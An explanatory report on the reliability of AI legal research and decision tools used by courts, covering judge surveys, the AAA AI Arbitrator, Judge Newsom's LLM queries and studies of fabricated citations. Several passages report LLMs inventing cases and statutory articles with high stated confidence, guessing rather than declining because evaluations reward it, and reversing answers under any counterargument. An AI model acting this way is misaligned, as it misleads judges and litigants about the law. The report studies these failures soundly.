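# The reliability of AI legal reasoning tools used by judges and lawyers

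## What automated legal reasoning systems are and how courts use them

Automated legal reasoning systems are computer programs that take a legal question or the facts of a dispute and return an answer with some legal basis attached. The answer may be a list of relevant cases, a summary of the filings, a draft ruling or a proposed outcome. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s, but judges and practising lawyers made little use of them until ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and legal publishers began adding similar software to the databases lawyers already searched. Judges, their law clerks, lawyers and people without lawyers now use these tools in live cases, and some court systems supply them to their judges.

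Whether anyone should rely on an automated legal reasoning system's output depends partly on how the system produces it, how people use it, and what the law requires of an answer.

### Precedent and the court hierarchy

A legal claim needs a supporting authority, which can be a statute, a rule or a past decision. In common-law countries such as the United States, England and Canada, lawyers and judges rely heavily on past decisions. Statutes leave gaps and use words like "reasonable", and judges settle what these mean case by case. Each decision can become a precedent, which later courts must or may follow.

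Whether a court must follow an earlier decision depends on where the court sits and which court made the decision. In the US federal system, district courts hold trials, courts of appeals review their decisions, and the Supreme Court is above both. For a federal district judge in Texas, decisions of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, are binding authority, meaning the judge has to follow them. A ruling from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, or from another judge on the same district court is only persuasive authority, so the judge may adopt its reasoning or decline to. On a question of Texas state law, the judge looks to the Texas Supreme Court instead. A search can therefore return a well-argued case on the right topic that the judge doesn't have to follow.

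Only part of a binding decision binds later courts. Suppose an appeals court rules that a landlord who knew about a broken stair must compensate a tenant who fell on it, and adds that a visiting friend would probably have won too. The rule about the tenant is the holding, the part that settles the case and can bind later courts. The comment about the friend is a passing remark and isn't binding. Courts rarely label their holdings, so later judges and lawyers have to work them out, and they argue about which situations each one covers. For example, they might argue about whether this holding applies to a landlord who should have known about the broken stair but didn't. A judge who thinks the difference matters will "distinguish" the old case and decide the new one differently.

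A precedent can also lose its authority if a higher court reverses it, a later court overrules it, or the legislature rewrites the statute it interpreted. The old text stays in the database, so legal publishers sell separate services that flag how later courts treated a case. Countries in the civil-law tradition, such as Brazil, start from written codes and give past decisions less formal weight, though certain rulings of Brazil's Supreme Court bind every court below it.

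### Rules, compared cases and generated text

Rule-based programs start from the statute. In the classic example, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer writes logical rules and the computer derives what follows from them. They published the work in 1986 as *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. Section 1 of the Act makes a person a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force and a parent was a citizen or settled in the country at the time of the birth. The program represents this as a conclusion (X is a citizen under section 1) with conditions for the place of birth, the date of birth and a parent's status on that date.

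To answer a question about a particular person, the program works backwards from the conclusion, looking for a rule that would establish each condition in turn. When there are no more rules to try, it prompts the user for the fact. To establish a parent's citizenship, it may have to apply the Act again to the previous generation. The chain of rules that leads to the answer also serves as the explanation, which anyone can check against the statute.

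A program like this can be wrong where the programmers misread the Act or Parliament has since amended it, but it does not make up law. It is also of little help with vague terms. If the answer depends on whether an applicant is "of good character", the program can only pass that question back to the user. Missing facts can also make its conclusions unreliable. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows otherwise. Prolog treats any statement it fails to prove as false, so the program can derive citizenship for the child simply because it lacks information, and new facts can overturn that conclusion.

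Case-comparing programs start from past decisions. HYPO, which Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s, handled American trade-secret disputes. People coded each past case by features that helped one side or the other, such as whether the owner had disclosed the secret to outsiders or whether the competitor had bribed an employee. For a new dispute, the program ranked the past cases by the features they shared with it, put forward the closest ones for each side, and listed the differences that the opponent could use to distinguish them. Later researchers built formal models of precedent from such features, which they call factors. The weak point is the coding. A fact that is not on the list of features cannot affect the result, even if it would have mattered greatly to a judge. Two readers may code the same decision differently. A trial court's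 ruling also counts for as much as an appeals court's unless someone has coded the rank of the court.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text, without hand-written rules or coded cases, and answers by generating text piece by piece. Its developers adjust billions of numerical settings until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of documents, then train it further to give useful answers. When a lawyer types in a question, the system computes a probability for each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This method can handle vague legal standards and facts described in plain language, which the older programs could not.

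But the system does not look anything up at any step in that loop. It assembles a case's name, court and year from fragments, as it does all other text, so it can produce a plausible citation that matches no real case. A reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist is called a fabricated citation. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American judges, quotes one judge whose law clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI system write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI memo were fake. The judge did not know which system the clerk had used.

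Retrieval-based tools search a legal database for passages, then give them to an LLM with the question and have it answer from them. The AI research products of Westlaw and Lexis, the two big American legal databases, work this way. Jaitley and colleagues observe that access to real cases helps such tools avoid fake ones, and that other errors, such as a wrong summary of a holding, are harder to get rid of. The search may miss the controlling case, or return one from the wrong court or one that a later court has overruled. The LLM still writes the answer, and it can cite a real case for a claim that the case does not support. With or without retrieval, the LLM also generates the reasons in its answer, so they may not describe how it reached that answer, and the same question may get a different answer the next time.

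Some American courts consult statistical risk scores, such as COMPAS, in bail and sentencing. These scores estimate, from a defendant's record and circumstances, how likely the defendant is to commit a new offence or miss a hearing. They differ from the systems above because they do not interpret law or cite authority.

### From finding cases to deciding them

The same LLM can be used to find cases, summarise documents, draft text, recommend an outcome or decide a case. Each of these uses is more directly involved in the ruling than the one before. All except deciding are decision support, which covers any use of a system in preparing a ruling that a human judge signs.

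Finding cases is the most common use, and it now happens in the courtroom. Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, told a bar conference in March 2026 that he had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

*Artificial intelligence & justice*, Sargeant's (2026) evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, reports that judges in England and Wales have had Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their own computer platform since April 2025. In September 2025, a judge of the First-tier Tax Tribunal became the first there to confirm using it in a reported decision. The judge used it to summarise the parties' documents and did all the evaluation without it. Errors in a summary matter even if it contains no law, because a judge who works from it relies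 on the facts it gives. One judge in the American survey had heard from a colleague about an AI summary of a transcript that included a witness who never testified.

Bloomberg Law reported that American federal judges are trying AI for routine drafting, including jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, writes the judgment himself and then has Copilot check the draft for internal inconsistencies, according to Sargeant. English judges also use AI to check anonymised judgments for combinations of details that would together identify a person.

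The most developed example of a system that recommends an outcome comes from private arbitration, in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision (the award) in place of a court's. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large arbitration provider, opened its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes only, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reported that the AAA had trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. The system also uses retrieval and confines its models to defined collections of text, as the AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* explains. The AAA's current product page, *AI Arbitrator*, adds commercial cases. A case must still have exactly two parties and be decided on documents alone, and both sides must opt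 in.

The parties file their arguments, evidence and legal authorities in turn, with ten business days for each round. The software summarises these filings, and the parties can correct or comment on the summaries. It then analyses the key issues, with feedback from a human arbitrator, and drafts an award with brief reasons and any damages due. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing. Filing a claim costs $2,500.

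According to the product page, only the human arbitrator decides the case. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), however, both parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator "make a preliminary decision", which the human reviews, revises as needed and finalises. Under the same rules, the software also picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster. The parties see only the signed award, not the draft or the analysis of the issues, and afterwards they can ask the arbitrator to correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. A losing party therefore cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or approved it without careful review.

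It is early to judge how well this works, because the AI Arbitrator had yet to issue its first award as of March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The AAA told Bloomberg Law that the tool can shorten a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a cut of 40 to 50 percent (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*). But the tool's product page reports early time savings of 20 to 25 percent, along with cost savings of 35 percent or more. These are the provider's own figures, and they do not measure whether the drafts get the law right. Lawyers can also use the technology without starting a case. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* describes a separate product, the Resolution Simulator, that gives a single party a non-binding simulated decision for planning and settlement talks.

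Courts that let a machine issue orders mostly use older kinds of software, and mostly for undisputed claims. German courts have processed debt claims by computer for decades, and the creditor gets a payment order without anyone examining whether the debt exists. If the debtor objects, the case goes to ordinary proceedings before a judge. For contested cases, courts that have stated a position keep AI out of the decision. Sargeant notes that the Scottish courts neither use AI nor are considering it for any form of judicial decision-making.

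A human can still, in effect, let the system decide without disclosing it, by signing whatever it produced. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award because of overreliance on AI. The article also raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance in an award without obvious errors. In the United States, *LaPaglia v. Valve* raised in court the related question of whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the job.

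### How many judges use these tools

The best numbers on federal judges' AI use come from a survey by Jaitley and colleagues, a Northwestern University team working with a federal judge, Xavier Rodriguez. The team drew a random sample of 502 from the 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges it counted, and emailed them a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025. Of the 502, 112 (22.3%) answered. Daniel Linna, one of the team's leaders, said in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that, to the team's knowledge, no earlier study of the subject had used a random sample.

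Of the judges who answered, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 5.4% used one daily. They tended to use tools from legal publishers they already knew. Westlaw's AI research features were the most widely used, at 38.4%, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT. Hardly any judges had tried Claude, and none had used Harvey or Legora, two products built for lawyers.

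Judges used AI mainly for preparatory work, with 30.0% using it for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only 1.8% used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents that go into the case file. Five judges (4.5%) used it to inform decisions and two (1.8%) selected "make decisions", though it is unclear from the questionnaire what those two meant. Judges reported somewhat more use by their staff, with 39.8% saying that others in their chambers used AI for legal research. That figure may well be too low, because several judges wrote that they did not know what their staff did, and law clerks do much of the research and first drafting in American courts.

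A third of the judges permit their staff to use AI (7.4% also encourage it), 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it without a formal ban, and 24.1% have no official policy. These categories overlap considerably, and most judges seem to allow AI for some tasks but not others, whichever category they chose. One judge who "formally prohibits" AI lets clerks use it for legal research on Westlaw, while one who "permits and encourages" it bars AI from generating the content of any order or opinion.

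The survey's 112 responses give a reported margin of error of about nine percentage points either way for the whole group. The margins for bankruptcy, magistrate and district judges separately are 14 to 17 points, larger than most of the differences between these groups, and only six appeals judges replied. These margins account for chance in sampling, but not for any difference between the judges who replied and the 390 who did not. If none of those 390 had ever used AI at work, the true share in the sample would be about 14%; if all of them had, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is believable, but nobody knows whether enthusiasts or sceptics were more likely to answer, or whether some users preferred to keep quiet.

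The wording of the questions also affected the answers. When asked about tasks rather than named tools, 51% of judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", but fifteen of them had just reported using one of the listed tools, including three who did so weekly. A fair reading is that about half to three-fifths of federal judges had at least tried AI by the end of 2025. The survey did not cover state judges, who make up most of the American judiciary.

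Justen's *Uso de IA pelos Tribunais e Juizes Brasileiros* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, in which about half of the country's judges and court staff reported having used generative AI. This is similar to the share above, but the comparison is rough because the Brazilian figure combines judges with staff and is at least a year older. Brazilian courts have also gone further in building their own systems. CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) lists 157 AI projects in 43 courts. Sargeant reports no comparable count of users for the United Kingdom in the review's opening survey of the field, but maps 45 tools in use or in development across administrative, civil and family justice. Only a small minority of these tools had a publicly available evaluation.

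## The argument that a court's tools must be reliable

Most judges who use AI use it for preparatory work and sign the ruling themselves. Since they answer for the ruling either way, it is not obvious why the tool should have to meet any standard of its own. The argument that it should has four premises:

1. A ruling is legitimate only if it rests on law that exists and applies to the case, and on reasons the judge answers for.
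2. A tool that supplies research or draft reasons shapes the ruling.
3. A court's error binds the parties and can become law for other people.
4. A judge who uses a tool to save time cannot redo all of its work.

The conclusion is that a court should use such a tool only if it meets a reliability standard the court set in advance. Reliability here covers both how often the tool is right on questions where the law has a right answer and whether its answers stay the same when nothing legally important has changed. A court that does not use the tool also meets this requirement.

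### Legitimacy, influence and binding errors

The first premise's requirement that a decision rest on valid law is hardly controversial. A decision that relies on an invented case, or on one that a higher court has overruled, lacks a legal basis even if the result is right. The premise also requires reasons that the judge answers for, which is a claim about the judge's role. In *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*, Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge who uses AI for legal research, argues that judges must reason through the facts and take full responsibility for every word they write.

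Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that people mostly accept a judge's opinion because it represents principled work from legal sources to a conclusion. A coherent opinion used to be decent evidence that someone had done that work. An LLM can produce the opinion without the work, so good legal prose is no longer much evidence of how the conclusion was reached.

How much an AI tool influences a ruling depends on how the judge uses it. It has little influence when it checks a finished judgment for inconsistencies. It has more when the judge uses it for research, because a judge who reads only the cases it returned cannot weigh one that it missed, and nothing in the draft judgment shows that a case is missing. It has the most influence when it drafts the reasons, though how strongly a draft sways a judge who would otherwise have disagreed with it is an empirical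 question.

The third premise is Schlegel's main concern. When a lawyer misuses AI, the court can punish the lawyer or strike the filing, and the damage usually ends with that case. Schlegel writes that a judge's ruling "becomes law", but this overstates the effect of trial court rulings, which don't bind other judges and can be reversed on appeal. The ABA Journal reports that a Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree that relied on fake case law, and that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings with made-up quotes and misstated outcomes. The federal judges withdrew their rulings only after litigants found the errors.

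Schlegel's point applies most strongly to the published decisions of appeals courts. Rosenbaum (2024), in *United States of America v. Joseph Deleon*, gives an example of a possible error that long predates AI. Joseph Deleon pointed a gun at a convenience-store cashier, took the money and some stamps, and left after about a minute. Nothing in the record indicates that he touched the cashier. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a higher sentence if anyone "was physically restrained" during a robbery. In 1994, a panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, had read this to cover any robber who leaves the victims no alternative but to comply.

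All three judges who heard Deleon's appeal thought that reading was wrong, and all three applied it. A panel of the court has to follow earlier panels until the Supreme Court or the full Eleventh Circuit overrules them, and there is no exception for arguments that the earlier panel overlooked. So a reading that none of the three would have adopted still added to a sentence thirty years later. (Several other appeals courts read the phrase the same way, so the three judges may be the ones who are mistaken.)

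### Checking, human error and delay

A tool's error rate hardly matters if the judge checks everything. Schlegel himself told the ABA Journal that AI should be treated like a first-year law clerk, with everything double-checked. Checking that a case exists takes about a minute, and when Schlegel has AI search a long trial record, the results cite the record, so he can go straight to the passage. But to find out whether a summary of 600 pages of testimony left out something important, someone has to read all 600 pages, and then the tool has saved no time.

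Checking and reliability can therefore only partly substitute for each other. If one AI memo in ten contains a serious error and the judge catches four out of five of these, one ruling in fifty rests on an error. If the tool errs in one memo in a hundred and the judge catches only half the errors, one ruling in two hundred does. These numbers are invented. To set a standard, a court needs to measure how often the tool errs and how many of those errors people catch. It has to measure the two together, because judges may check less carefully when a tool is usually right.

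Clerks and judges make mistakes too, with or without AI. The law professors Coan and Surden point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* that the choice between an LLM and a human is always comparative. This is a good objection to demanding perfection. A court's tools must still be reliable, but the standard should be that a tool does at least as well as the person whose work it replaces, on the same task. Experiments that compare models with judges provide some evidence of whether it does.

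An AI tool that makes mistakes as often as a law clerk could still be riskier for courts. Clerks in different chambers make different mistakes, but hundreds of judges who use the same product may all get the same one. A judge can also ask a clerk which cases they read and why they left one out. An LLM's answer to that question would be more generated text, which may not reflect how it produced the original result.

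A strict standard also has drawbacks, because slow courts and unaffordable lawyers cause injustice too. Coan and Surden see the most promise for LLMs in lower courts with huge caseloads and relatively simple questions. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer whose experiments Grimmelmann and colleagues discuss, would fully automate veterans' benefit appeals. An LLM would apply the benefits manual to the veteran's documents, and the veteran could be allowed to appeal to a human judge if people were uneasy about this. If the system proved too strict, Unikowsky would adjust the prompts until a satisfactory percentage of veterans got benefits.

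That last suggestion is a poor test, since a system can grant benefits to the right percentage of veterans and still pick the wrong ones. Veterans without a lawyer would also be the least likely to notice a mistake. But the objection affects how high the standard should be. A court might reasonably accept more errors where the alternative is a two-year wait and appeals are cheap than where someone may go to prison. Researchers can measure how much time a tool saves once checking is counted and how many errors it adds, but how many extra errors to accept to avoid a year's delay is a value judgement.

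Precedent also often leaves more than one answer open, and it is then unclear which one a reliable tool should give. For example, federal appeals courts disagree about whether robbers have "physically restrained" people when they restrict their movement with a gun alone. By Rosenbaum's count, four courts besides the Eleventh Circuit hold that they have. At least three require more than that, and one weighs five factors. In the Eleventh Circuit, however, precedent had already settled the question, and a tool that gave a Florida trial judge the most natural reading of the text would have been wrong.

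So even where judges disagree about a phrase, a tool still has much to get right, such as which decisions exist and which of them bind the court. How much that leaves open in a typical case is partly an empirical question. Where the law does leave a choice open, the tool should make that choice visible, and its answer should not depend on irrelevant details. Kevin Newsom, another member of the *Deleon* panel, made the best-known attempt by a judge to use LLMs on a question like this.

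### Judge Newsom's questions to ChatGPT

Newsom (2024) described his first attempt in a concurrence (a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result) in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*. James Snell had installed a ground-level trampoline, with a retaining wall around the pit and a decorative wooden cap, and a child was allegedly hurt on it. Snell's insurance policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the term.

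Newsom holds that judges should give words their ordinary meaning unless the text clearly indicates a special one. He checked dictionaries for the meaning of "landscaping" but found no test that worked. Requiring it to be natural would exclude walkways, and requiring it to be for looks would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. He had once regraded his own yard for a practical reason and thought of it as landscaping. The photographs of Snell's trampoline did not look like landscaping to him, but he could not say why.

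So he had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Its definition covered changes to the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", with paths and fences among the examples. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and ChatGPT answered yes. Google's Bard was less definite but leaned the same way. None of this affected the result. The court ruled for the insurer because Snell had denied in his application that he did any work on playground equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy.

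Newsom takes the answers seriously mainly because of the training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, was trained on more than 400 billion words, and he believes that such data range from novels to comment threads, so a model's predictions should reflect how ordinary people use a word. LLMs can also use context to distinguish "bat" the animal from "bat" the sports equipment. They cost little or nothing, while surveying the public is impractical for a court.

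He also thinks LLMs may leave judges less discretion than dictionaries do, provided the judge publishes the questions and answers, as he did. Judges seldom explain why they preferred one dictionary definition to another. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025), which rejects his proposal, gives an example of the problem. In 2022 a federal judge in Florida struck down the mask mandate on public transport after choosing between two dictionary senses of "sanitation". Researchers who later analysed the word themselves came to the opposite conclusion.

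Newsom accepts that LLMs make things up, that they may underrepresent people who write little online, and that lawyers or judges could shop around for the model and prompt that give the answer they want. He replies largely that existing methods have the same faults: "Flesh-and-blood lawyers hallucinate too." But when a lawyer misstates a case, the opposing lawyer has good reason to expose it. When a judge privately asks a chatbot a question, the parties can't check the answer before the ruling, and they can check it afterwards only if the judge discloses the exchange.

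He rejects "robo judges" and wants LLM answers used only as one more data point alongside dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation. He also came to think that the trampoline question was the wrong one to ask, because LLMs are better at describing general usage than at applying a word to particular facts.

In his concurrence to Rosenbaum's opinion in *Deleon*, Newsom turned to AI models again because he knew of no reputable dictionary that defines the whole phrase "physically restrained". He asked Claude the same question twice and was worried when the answers differed slightly. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each. The 30 answers varied in length and examples, but all centred on bodily contact, force or some physical object. Newsom calls this the "common core" and argues that a survey of real speakers would also show small variations around a shared meaning.

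The common core of the answers matched his own view that pointing a gun is not enough, but it is less helpful in borderline cases. One of Claude's ten answers included blocking someone's path, as the robbers did to one victim in a First Circuit case that Rosenbaum counts among the broad readings. The answers also could not change Deleon's sentence, however good they were as evidence of ordinary meaning, because the 1994 precedent controlled it.

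### How stable the answers are and what they measure

Grimmelmann and colleagues see two gaps in experiments like Newsom's. The reliability gap is that nobody has shown that the results are consistent enough to depend on. The epistemic gap is that nobody has shown that the results measure what they are supposed to.

To test reliability, they put Newsom's two *Snell* questions to GPT-3.5 again and got the opposite answer: installing an in-ground trampoline is "not typically considered landscaping". The answer changed because it depends on how ChatGPT words the definition it gives first, which varies slightly by chance each time. If the definition ends its examples with "other features", the model is three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it. If the definition contains the phrase "ordinary meaning", the model tends to exclude it.

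The user's wording also matters. In 1,000 runs, Newsom's phrasing produced "yes" twice as often as "no", but "whats landscaping mean?" produced "no" six times as often as "yes". What an insurance policy covers presumably doesn't depend on how someone words a question about it.

A more technical method did no better. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, whose article *Generative Interpretation* influenced Newsom, looked at the probabilities a model assigned to words instead of reading its answers. One of their examples was a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of the marriage up to the filing for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. The model assigned the word "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%.

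That model is no longer available, so Grimmelmann and colleagues tried the question on a later model from the same company. It was more than twice as likely to answer "first" as "second". But when the answer was worded as "the date of the ... filing" rather than "the ... filing", "second" was five times as likely as "first". When they made the question multiple-choice, most versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 tended to choose option A regardless of which filing it stood for.

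Newsom's 30 queries in *Deleon* address some of these problems. Repeating the query averages out random variation, and using three models reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. But he used the same wording throughout, so his results don't show whether different wording would have changed the answer. The models in all of these tests date from 2022 to 2024, and today's far stronger ones may well be more consistent. A court could check by running the same tests on any tool before adopting it.

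Better models would not close the epistemic gap by themselves, because a tool can give the same answer every time and still be a poor guide to what English speakers mean. Newsom's point about training data explains why an LLM might capture ordinary usage, but many earlier text generators also learned from real writing and captured it very poorly. Establishing whether an LLM does better requires comparing its answers with an accepted benchmark.

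Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and a survey in which 2,800 English speakers had said, for instance, whether a bicycle is a vehicle. According to Grimmelmann and colleagues, the results of three of the four methods they tried differed significantly from the survey. Pruss and Allen, who draw partly on the same study, report that LLM-based methods can produce results that correlate significantly with the survey. Both can be true, because a model may rank cars above bicycles and bicycles above strollers, as people do, while its estimates of how many people would call each one a vehicle are still far off.

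Whoever runs the comparison also has to choose the benchmark beforehand. Unikowsky had Claude decide 37 Supreme Court cases, and it reached the Court's result in 27 (73%). He did not treat the other ten as errors, because he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. He may have been right about some of them, but if a persuasive answer counts as correct, hardly any result could show that a fluent system is unreliable.

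Pruss and Allen object even to a tool that passes such a test. They assume, for the sake of argument, that an LLM can predict very accurately what ordinary people take a legal text to mean. Suppose a sign in a park reads "no vehicles", and a model correctly predicts that most people would call an ambulance a vehicle. A judge still has to decide whether the rule keeps an ambulance out, and on their view that is inevitably a question of values, which no fact about usage can settle. They also do not think crowdsourced meaning makes a ruling more democratic, since the people whose writing went into the training data did not enact the rule.

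This objection does not depend on evidence. It applies to dictionaries and surveys as much as to LLMs when judges treat them as proof of what the law requires, so a judge committed to ordinary meaning will probably reject it. It has little bearing on simpler uses of AI, such as checking whether a case exists or whether a higher court has overruled it, because these are not questions of values.

### The judgement that goes into the prompt

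Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment" for constitutional cases, which holds that when a court removes value judgements from one part of the process, they reappear in another. *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2024), a shorter version of the argument, gives an example from the Third Amendment, which forbids quartering soldiers in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. Coan and Surden asked ChatGPT and Claude whether it also stops a state governor from moving in uninvited. ChatGPT answered no, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude answered yes, because the amendment protects homes from the government. Human judges disagree in the same way, but they usually know they are choosing, whereas a judge who asked only one of these systems might not realise there was a choice.

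They also had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus decide two cases that had divided the Supreme Court, *Dobbs* on abortion and *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* on race in university admissions. The two models agreed closely with each other, but their answers depended heavily on the instructions. When the prompt specified no interpretive method, both followed the existing precedents and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. They did the same when told to decide as liberal judges who think the Constitution's meaning develops over time. When told to apply originalism, which holds that the text keeps the meaning it had when adopted, both overruled the precedents.

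Coan and Surden then gave both models standard counterarguments to their initial answers, and the models reversed those answers every time. Human judges also change their minds when they hear the other side, but any first-year law student could make these arguments. If a model reverses its answer every time it is given one, the outcome depends on when the judge stops asking.

If the instructions given to a model can decide the case, a court's standard has to cover both the model and how judges use it: who words the question, which interpretive method the prompt specifies, and whether the judge tried other wordings and put the other side's case. For difficult questions, Coan and Surden recommend asking in several ways and considering counterarguments. They are more comfortable with judges using LLMs for research or to look for weak points in their own reasoning, and think courts might eventually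 use them for routine constitutional questions that precedent clearly answers. Even then, someone has to decide which questions are routine. A mistake there would be hard to spot later, because judges give the least scrutiny to cases they treat as routine.

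## Citations to cases that do not exist

The simplest requirement a court can set for its tools is that every cited authority exists. For an American case, several details have to match one real decision. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) uses the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). This citation gives the parties' names, the volume of the Federal Reporter's second series (997), the page where the decision begins (762), the page with the relevant passage (767), the court (the Tenth Circuit) and the year.

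Some fabricated citations do not lead to any case, while others combine the name of one case with the numbers of another. One ChatGPT model placed *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, but Liu and colleagues found that the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Someone who looks up those numbers in a database will find a real case and may not notice that it is the wrong one.

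The best-known fabrication comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York, in which a lawyer filed a brief with decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.*, supposedly a 2018 ruling of the Eleventh Circuit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that the real *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings* is an unrelated case from a different court. The fake *Varghese* had a full text, which cited other fake cases.

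### Why a model makes up a case

An LLM generates a citation piece by piece in a very regular format: two names separated by "v.", a number, one of a fairly small set of abbreviations, another number, a court and a year. This format appears so often in training data that the model learns it thoroughly. But the model has to learn separately which numbers belong to each case, and a little-known case may appear only a few times in the data. If the model hasn't learned the right numbers, it still generates some, and the resulting citation looks just like a correct one.

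Randomness in picking the fragments can make this worse, but it is not the main cause. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran most of their tests with the randomness turned off, so the models gave their most probable answers, which were still often false.

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tested citations to statutes rather than cases, using questions about which article of a data-protection law governs a given matter. Half the questions were about the European Union's GDPR, which is widely discussed online, and half were about Saudi Arabia's much less discussed equivalent. On direct questions, the three freely available models tested named the right GDPR article 94% to 100% of the time. For the Saudi law, they named the right article 7% to 40% of the time and a wrong one 60% to 77% of the time, although the instructions allowed them to answer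 that they were unsure. Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference, which suggests that the problem was how little the models had learned about the Saudi law.

On the Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, and the most common error was to be off by one. The models' stated confidence was at least 0.8 for 91% of the wrong citations, so a user could not have used it to screen them out. Most of the wrongly cited articles exist, which makes these unsupported citations, strictly speaking. But the Saudi law has only 43 articles, so a plausible guess usually matches a real one, whereas a guessed case name, volume and page will almost never match a real decision.

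Kalai and colleagues, as summarised in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), argue that models guess instead of declining to answer because training and evaluation reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right is then worth 0.05 points on average, and declining is worth nothing, so the best strategy is always to guess. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would be better than declining only when the chance of being right was above 50%. If it lost nine points, which may be closer to how a judge would see a fake case, the chance would have to be above 90%.

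Models tend to guess at citations. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) described legal questions from 1,000 real American opinions to 21 models and asked them to name, from memory, the authorities the court had cited. The best model scored below 7 out of 100. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model invented cases, because it could also lose points for naming a real case that the court had not cited. But on this and two similar tasks, 20 of the 21 models gave a specific citation or case in more than 94% of their low-scoring answers.

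The instructions may have encouraged this, since they told the models to act as legal research experts and list the cases directly. When Chen and colleagues added explicit instructions about uncertainty, the models declined more often, but the citations they did give were no more accurate, since a prompt can't supply a page number that the model never learned.

Demir found a similar tendency in October 2026 with a different task. Each model read a passage from a court opinion and chose which of several holdings the cited case stood for, with "none of these" as an option. When the right holding was missing, six LLMs still chose a wrong one in 38% to 86% of items. The 86% was for GPT-4o-mini, an old model, but newer ones also did badly. These were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models might do much better.

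### How often models fabricate citations

The earliest systematic figures, from Dahl and colleagues, are now mainly of historical interest. They drew random cases from all three levels of the federal courts and asked four models questions about each, from whether it existed to what it held and how it related to another case. The share of false answers ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did better on newer and more prominent cases and on more prominent courts, as one would expect if they fabricate less about cases that appear more often in the training data.

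Dahl and colleagues gave ChatGPT real cases, often obscure ones, and counted any false statement about them toward the 58%. People often misquote that figure as the share of ChatGPT's citations that were fake. When a lawyer asks for help with a brief, by contrast, the model chooses the cases, and it will tend to choose ones that appeared often in its training data.

Liu and colleagues measured something closer to that situation. They collected court filings in which AI had fabricated citations and worked out what prompts could have produced them. They then gave these 92 prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models, each of which had been the default for free users. One prompt describes a woman who cannot afford the court's filing fee and has to share a bank account with her husband. It asks for an objection, citing relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving the fee.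 The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions.

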